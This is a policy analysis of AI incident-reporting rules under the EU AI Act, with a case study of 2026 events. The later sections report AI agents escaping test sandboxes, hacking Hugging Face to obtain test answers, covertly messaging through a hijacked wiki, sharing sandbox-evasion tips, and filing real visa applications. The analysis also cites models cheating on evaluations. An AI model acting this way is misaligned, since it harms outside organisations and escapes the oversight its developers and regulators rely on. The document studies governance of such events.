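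Arnold and Llerena also warn that a company gains by assessing less if it must report only what it finds in a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments. Either a safe harbour or a minimum standard would reduce this incentive, but a minimum standard would not require the authority to give up any penalties.

Part of the argument for publicity is that more people can learn from a public report. After the Hugging Face breach, academics, critics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors publicly asked how hard the test environment had been to escape and what instructions the models had received. Arnold and Llerena think that further investigation will go much better because this discussion was public. Hoefer (2026) similarly argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that AI harms are easier to deal with when everyone works from the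 same factual record.

If reports are kept confidential, victims may not learn that they have grounds to sue. The new product liability rules let a court order a company to hand over evidence, but only after someone sues. A patient who received the wrong treatment may not know that an AI system misread the scan, and may never find out if the hospital's regulator and the provider both keep the report confidential.

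Publishing a full report can also do harm, by showing attackers how to get past a safeguard or by giving competitors trade secrets. Arnold and Llerena take both dangers seriously and favour publication only where it is appropriate. Delay and redaction would help in many cases, since a description of a security hole is much less dangerous once the company has fixed it.

### A separate channel for lesser events

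The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association funded by its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that governments should not use the same mechanism for incident reporting and information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a legal threshold. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange about dangers among companies, researchers and governments.

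According to the Forum, the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losing out to competitors. It would therefore leave most near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels, and keep compulsory reports for events that meet precise thresholds. It also says that sharing should not itself create a duty to report. Otherwise, an engineer who tells peers at another company about a strange test result might trigger a reporting deadline, and the engineer's own company lawyers would soon advise against sharing such results.

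The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including model autonomy and the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or tests. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples or figures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) described the details of how the agreement was implemented and used as unclear. Outsiders still can't tell whether members share their embarrassing failures or mainly news about hackers, which they can pass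 on with little harm to themselves. Companies outside the group, such as xAI and France's Mistral, may not receive the warnings.

The Forum and GovAI disagree most directly about near misses. The Forum fears that broad duties would bury important reports under trivial ones, and this is a real danger. Arnold and Llerena cite the evaluation group METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt were a reportable near miss, the AI Office would receive more reports than it could read. But a narrower rule could cover, for instance, only cases in which a model gains access to an outside computer system without permission. This rule would cover few events, including some of the most informative. If only serious harm had to be reported, the AI Office might learn about a dangerous capability only after it had hurt someone.

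The Forum's other practical complaint is that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause already. EU law mostly avoids this problem because the first report need not explain the cause. The Forum's point that receiving reports doesn't guarantee the ability to act on them is stronger, given how few people the AI Office has.

### Whether protection produces more reports

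Much of the dispute depends on how companies respond to incentives, which a simple model can make clearer. Let F be what a company expects to lose in fines and lawsuits over its fault, and let C be the extra penalty for hiding the incident. If q is the probability that the authority finds out anyway, a company that cares only about money will report when

F < q × (F + C).

Suppose the fine for a fault is €20 million and the additional penalty for concealing it is €80 million. The company reports if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20%. A safe harbour that halves the fine for companies that report lowers this threshold to 10%. Doubling the penalty for concealment lowers it almost as much, to 11%. Doubling the fine for the fault raises the threshold to 33%, so the company becomes less likely to report. The open letter's proposal to check companies' claims would raise the chance of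 discovery.

Protecting companies that report incidents is compatible with punishing those that conceal them. The conflict is over fines for the faults that reports reveal. The model leaves out another purpose of those fines, which is to give companies a reason to prevent incidents. The same calculation applies to whether a company includes each awkward fact in a report, except that a missing fact is usually harder to discover than a missing report.

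The best-known evidence for protection comes from Danish air traffic control. Before 2001, controllers who reported an error risked punishment, and few reported any. A 2001 law protected them from punishment for what they reported within 72 hours and kept the reports confidential. It excluded accidents, sabotage and errors due to drink or drugs. Failing to report remained an offence. The air traffic service received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network.

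The increase in reports is so large that the law almost certainly caused most of it. It is less clear which part of the law did so, because protection, confidentiality and the penalty for not reporting were introduced at the same time. Most of the new reports must have concerned minor events, since Danish airspace did not have hundreds of near collisions a year. The increase is still a success, because the system is meant to find problems early.

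Data breach reporting, however, suggests that a shield may not be necessary. Under the GDPR, companies generally have to notify the authority of a breach within 72 hours, and the notification can lead to a fine. The law firm DLA Piper, which surveys the authorities every year, still counted more than 59,000 notifications in the first eight months after the rules took effect in May 2018, and an average of 363 a day in the year to January 2025. Fear of fines evidently does not stop all reporting, but nobody knows how many breaches companies keep quiet about.

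By January 2020 the Netherlands had received more than 40,000 breach notifications and Italy fewer than 2,000, although Italy has more than three times as many people and the maximum fines are the same. Germany is the country whose law protects companies that notify, yet it had received about 37,600, roughly a fifth of the Dutch rate per person. Protection therefore can't be the main reason for the differences between countries. Habit probably matters more, as Dutch companies had been under a national duty to report breaches since 2016.

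Neither case shows for certain what a few large AI companies would do. The Danish law protected individual employees, who feared for their jobs and licences. An AI company has lawyers who weigh each disclosure, and it may fear the reaction of customers and investors more than a fine. A safe harbour would not protect it from that reaction. Many data breaches, meanwhile, are routine mistakes, such as an email sent to the wrong person, which companies can report on a standard form with little explanation. An AI incident may instead result from a decision by senior managers.

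The small numbers are also a problem for GovAI's proposed pilot. If reports rose from three a year to six, the safe harbour might be the reason, but so might more capable models. Measuring candour would be more useful. Where an independent investigator later examined the same incident, the AI Office could check how many of the important facts the company had disclosed in its report.

### Whether one authority can both learn and punish

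*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and dams. It finds that systems rarely aim both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because the two aims often require opposite designs. A voluntary system run by a regulator fails if the prospect of fines deters the people who should use it. The paper suggests that governments may need several systems, each with one aim.

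American aviation partly shields reports from enforcement. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence. NASA removes the names before it passes on the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids the penalty, though the regulator can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source.

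For general-purpose models in the EU, the AI Office both receives incident reports and enforces the rules. The EU could have companies report near misses to a body that cannot impose fines, such as its cybersecurity agency ENISA, but that body would need the kind of experts the AI Office is already struggling to hire. It might also learn of a dangerous model that only the AI Office can take off the market. It would therefore need permission to break confidentiality in an emergency, and companies would want to know in advance what counts as an emergency.

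Removing names would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots might have misread the same instruction, but only a handful of companies could have built an unreleased model that broke out of a test environment, so anyone at the AI Office who read an anonymous report of that kind could probably guess whose it was. The anonymised reports that Kolt and colleagues, and Arnold and Llerena, suggest have the same weakness, although combined figures on common failures would be safer.

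For serious incidents, there is a stronger case for having the same authority receive reports and enforce the law. After a death, the authority may have to order a recall within days, so it cannot wait for another body to decide what to pass on. The Forum's two channels allow for this, but they leave open who decides that an event was only a near miss. If the company alone decides, it can choose the confidential channel whenever the facts are unclear.

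### Who should see the reports

Kolt and colleagues propose sharing details of how companies build and train models only with governments. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information themselves. This condition gives companies a reason to take part, but a small company with nothing to contribute could miss a warning about a fault in its own model. Urgent safety warnings should therefore probably go to everyone.

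Arnold and Llerena would let authorities share reports with legislators, allied governments and, where appropriate, the public. They argue that most of the effort of reporting goes into writing the report, so an authority that does not share it loses most of the benefit. GovAI wants developers to share the lessons across the industry, which does not require them to publish the report.

Other developers mainly need to know the technical cause and how to fix it, and they can often use this information without knowing which company was at fault. A victim, such as a rejected job applicant, needs to know that the hiring tool was faulty, who made it and when the fault occurred, but has little use for an explanation of the model's training. An authority could give each group what it needs without releasing the whole report. Companies would still object to telling applicants about the fault, because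 some applicants would sue.

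## What the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 showed

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. In September, outside researchers drew attention to two more incidents, both involving OpenAI. The four incidents are the first practical test of the reporting duty for general-purpose models in Article 55.

### The four incidents

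On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Arnold and Llerena identify the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the incident.

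Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its Claude models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of three organisations.

A Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It is unclear whether Anthropic also filed a formal incident report. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The official's and Benifei's statements can both be true, because what a company tells the AI Office is confidential and does not automatically reach members of Parliament.

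The third incident had begun in the spring, when OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another for two months, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Reuters had established that the company's leaders knew about it weeks before they said anything.

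Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the AI Office. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed a report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from 18 September, says that OpenAI did not report the incident, and links to an article on what seem to be the same remarks by the Commission. Regnier, as quoted, mentions "the incident report" without naming the wiki, so one outlet may have confused a report on the wiki with the report on Hugging Face. The Commission could prevent such confusion without revealing trade secrets by publishing the company's name and the date of each report.

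The fourth incident concerns RubyGems, an online software registry. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI says its agents used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) states that the Act required a report on RubyGems, but this is far from certain.

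On 16 September OpenAI published further cases of what it calls misalignment, in which models take actions nobody intended, and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. It had promised a disclosure framework when it confirmed the wiki incident, and had said the industry should agree on common standards. The framework may make incidents known sooner, but a company's internal rules can't determine its obligations to the AI Office.

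### Whether the companies had to report

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of an AI model from the Act until a company places the model on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters of the think tank cep, concludes that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting duty. The breach involved an internal test of an unreleased model, and Küsters reads Article 55(1)(c) as covering only models on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators also examine accidents on test flights.

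The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape from a simulation hardly fits that definition, even if the agent hacks a real company. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Avoiding such a gap is a good reason to want the Act to apply, but the wording of Article 2(8) remains an obstacle.

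The European Commission reads the Act more broadly than Küsters does. It told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. The Act's text partly supports this. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to deal with risks that stem from the development, release and use of their models. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, a duty that can arise before training ends. But the clause on serious incidents, Article 55(1)(c), doesn't mention development.

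The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it interprets the exemption. If the exemption covers models that escape from tests, he thinks the Act needs an update, because the risk arises once the technology is available, even if the public cannot use it yet.

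A memorandum by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, analyses four readings of Article 2(1) under which the Act could cover models that companies use internally, as well as arguments against covering them. A company that has five days to report a cybersecurity breach is unlikely to have time to assess all of these before reporting.

Bastians and Herbosch, unlike Küsters, consider the Hugging Face incident reportable, although Fischer and Presta cite Bastians and Herbosch's article for the opposite view. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol supports a duty to report. If this model was already on the EU market, the exemption for pre-release testing in Article 2(8) would not cover its part in the test. OpenAI says that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, but the definition of a serious incident also includes indirect causes. This argument would fail for an escape that involved only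 unreleased models, and Küsters's reading would then be hard to rebut.

Even if the Act applies, the event must have led to one of the four listed harms, and Fischer and Presta find none in the attack on Hugging Face. Point (c), on fundamental rights, might apply if the agents reached personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. But they say that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data.

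The Hugging Face breach fits more easily into the Code of Practice, which has its own category for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, and according to act legal, its reporting commitments cover a model's entire lifecycle. The Commission's guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the Code is voluntary and the guidance is not binding, so neither can widen a legal duty.

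The case for a legal duty to report is weaker for the wiki and RubyGems incidents. The agents stole nothing from the wiki and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so The Next Web sees no obvious deadline for a report. If OpenAI's account of the RubyGems incident is correct, it also did no harm. OpenAI may have had no duty to report either incident, although a regulator responsible for loss of control would surely want to know that agents had exchanged messages on someone else's website for two months.

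### What followed the reports

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before it could fine anyone under Article 55. From 24 August, the AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. MLex describes these requests as the office's first regulatory move under the Act. The office asked how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

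On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

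Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the Commission's action an investigation, as did other outlets. The Commission speaks only of requests for information, which it can send without opening formal proceedings.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It was still asking for the number of incidents almost four months after the first disclosures, which suggests that the companies' reports had not given it a full count.

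Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, then, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings and imposed no fines.

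The investigations may end up focusing on risk assessment rather than reporting. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could base such a case on Article 55(1)(b), which mentions development, and would not have to prove that any of the events was a serious incident. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers the breaches, because they happened during tests. If the Commission succeeds anyway, the companies' own disclosures will have helped it punish the underlying fault, which is what supporters of a safe harbour worry about.

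The incidents cannot yet show how useful reports are to people who sue. Because Hugging Face is a company, it could not rely on the new Product Liability Directive. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, raised a further difficulty in an interview with Soares. Under the directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should assess what the company did to prevent it. In such a court case, the root cause analysis in an incident report could be some of the best evidence available.

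### Why some incidents went unreported

OpenAI and Anthropic both went to the Commission before it had the power to fine them, which shows that companies sometimes report without that threat, although the power was only days away. OpenAI could also hardly have kept the Hugging Face breach secret, because Hugging Face had already detected the attack and was likely to look for its source. Even a company that cared only about money would have reported in that situation. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour because the company found the three break-ins in its own records, but it came just after OpenAI's, when any large AI company could expect questions about its own tests.

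Anthropic has since reported other incidents. Hoefer describes one in which a model could not open a practice copy of a US government form, found the real form online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the US government.

Outsiders were the first to notice the attack on Hugging Face, and they brought the wiki and RubyGems incidents to light. GovAI observes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already have reporting rules. Part of the reason is that companies can't report incidents they miss. According to The Next Web, no monitoring detected the agents on the wiki. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI's leaders said nothing in public for weeks after they knew about the wiki.

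OpenAI also had a warning before the Hugging Face breach. Küsters recounts that OpenAI's test agents had turned an internal software tool into a message board, where they shared ways of getting around the sandbox. OpenAI discovered the board and reset it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the agents later reached Hugging Face. The Act did not require OpenAI to report the first message board, because a near miss is not a serious incident. The AI Office probably could not have prevented the breach even if it had known about the board, but it could have asked whether resetting it was enough.

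OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, which appears to be its most serious known incident, but filed nothing on RubyGems. This suggests that fear of fines was not the main reason for its silence on RubyGems, since a company that feared fines would have most reason to hide its worst incident. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, which is probably the better explanation. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Hugging Face breach was also the incident that OpenAI was least able to hide. Both motives can also apply, since fear of a fine gives a company a reason to adopt a narrow interpretation as long as the law allows one.

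An incident in Australia suggests that companies may also delay reporting until they have finished investigating. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month before telling the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. This explanation is convenient for OpenAI but plausible, and it supports the Code's approach of requiring a short first report before the cause is known.

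Supporters of a safe harbour could point out that Bloomberg names only OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of the planned investigations. Google, whose Gemini model also hacked three companies, said nothing publicly until September. If the AI Office investigates the two companies that came forward but not Google, others may conclude that it is safer to delay disclosure. Google's absence could have other explanations, such as the later date of its disclosure, and the Commission may still investigate it.

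OpenAI was responsible for three of the four incidents, so they may be better evidence about OpenAI than about AI companies in general. Nobody knows how many incidents both companies and outsiders have missed, or how a fine would affect later reports, since no company has been fined yet. The Commission could learn more by stating in its guidance that signatories of the Code should report every escape from a test environment, whether or not it causes harm. If companies then reported minor escapes, they had probably held back earlier because it was unclear what they should report. If outsiders kept finding escapes that companies had known about and not reported, fear of penalties or bad publicity would be the more likely reason.
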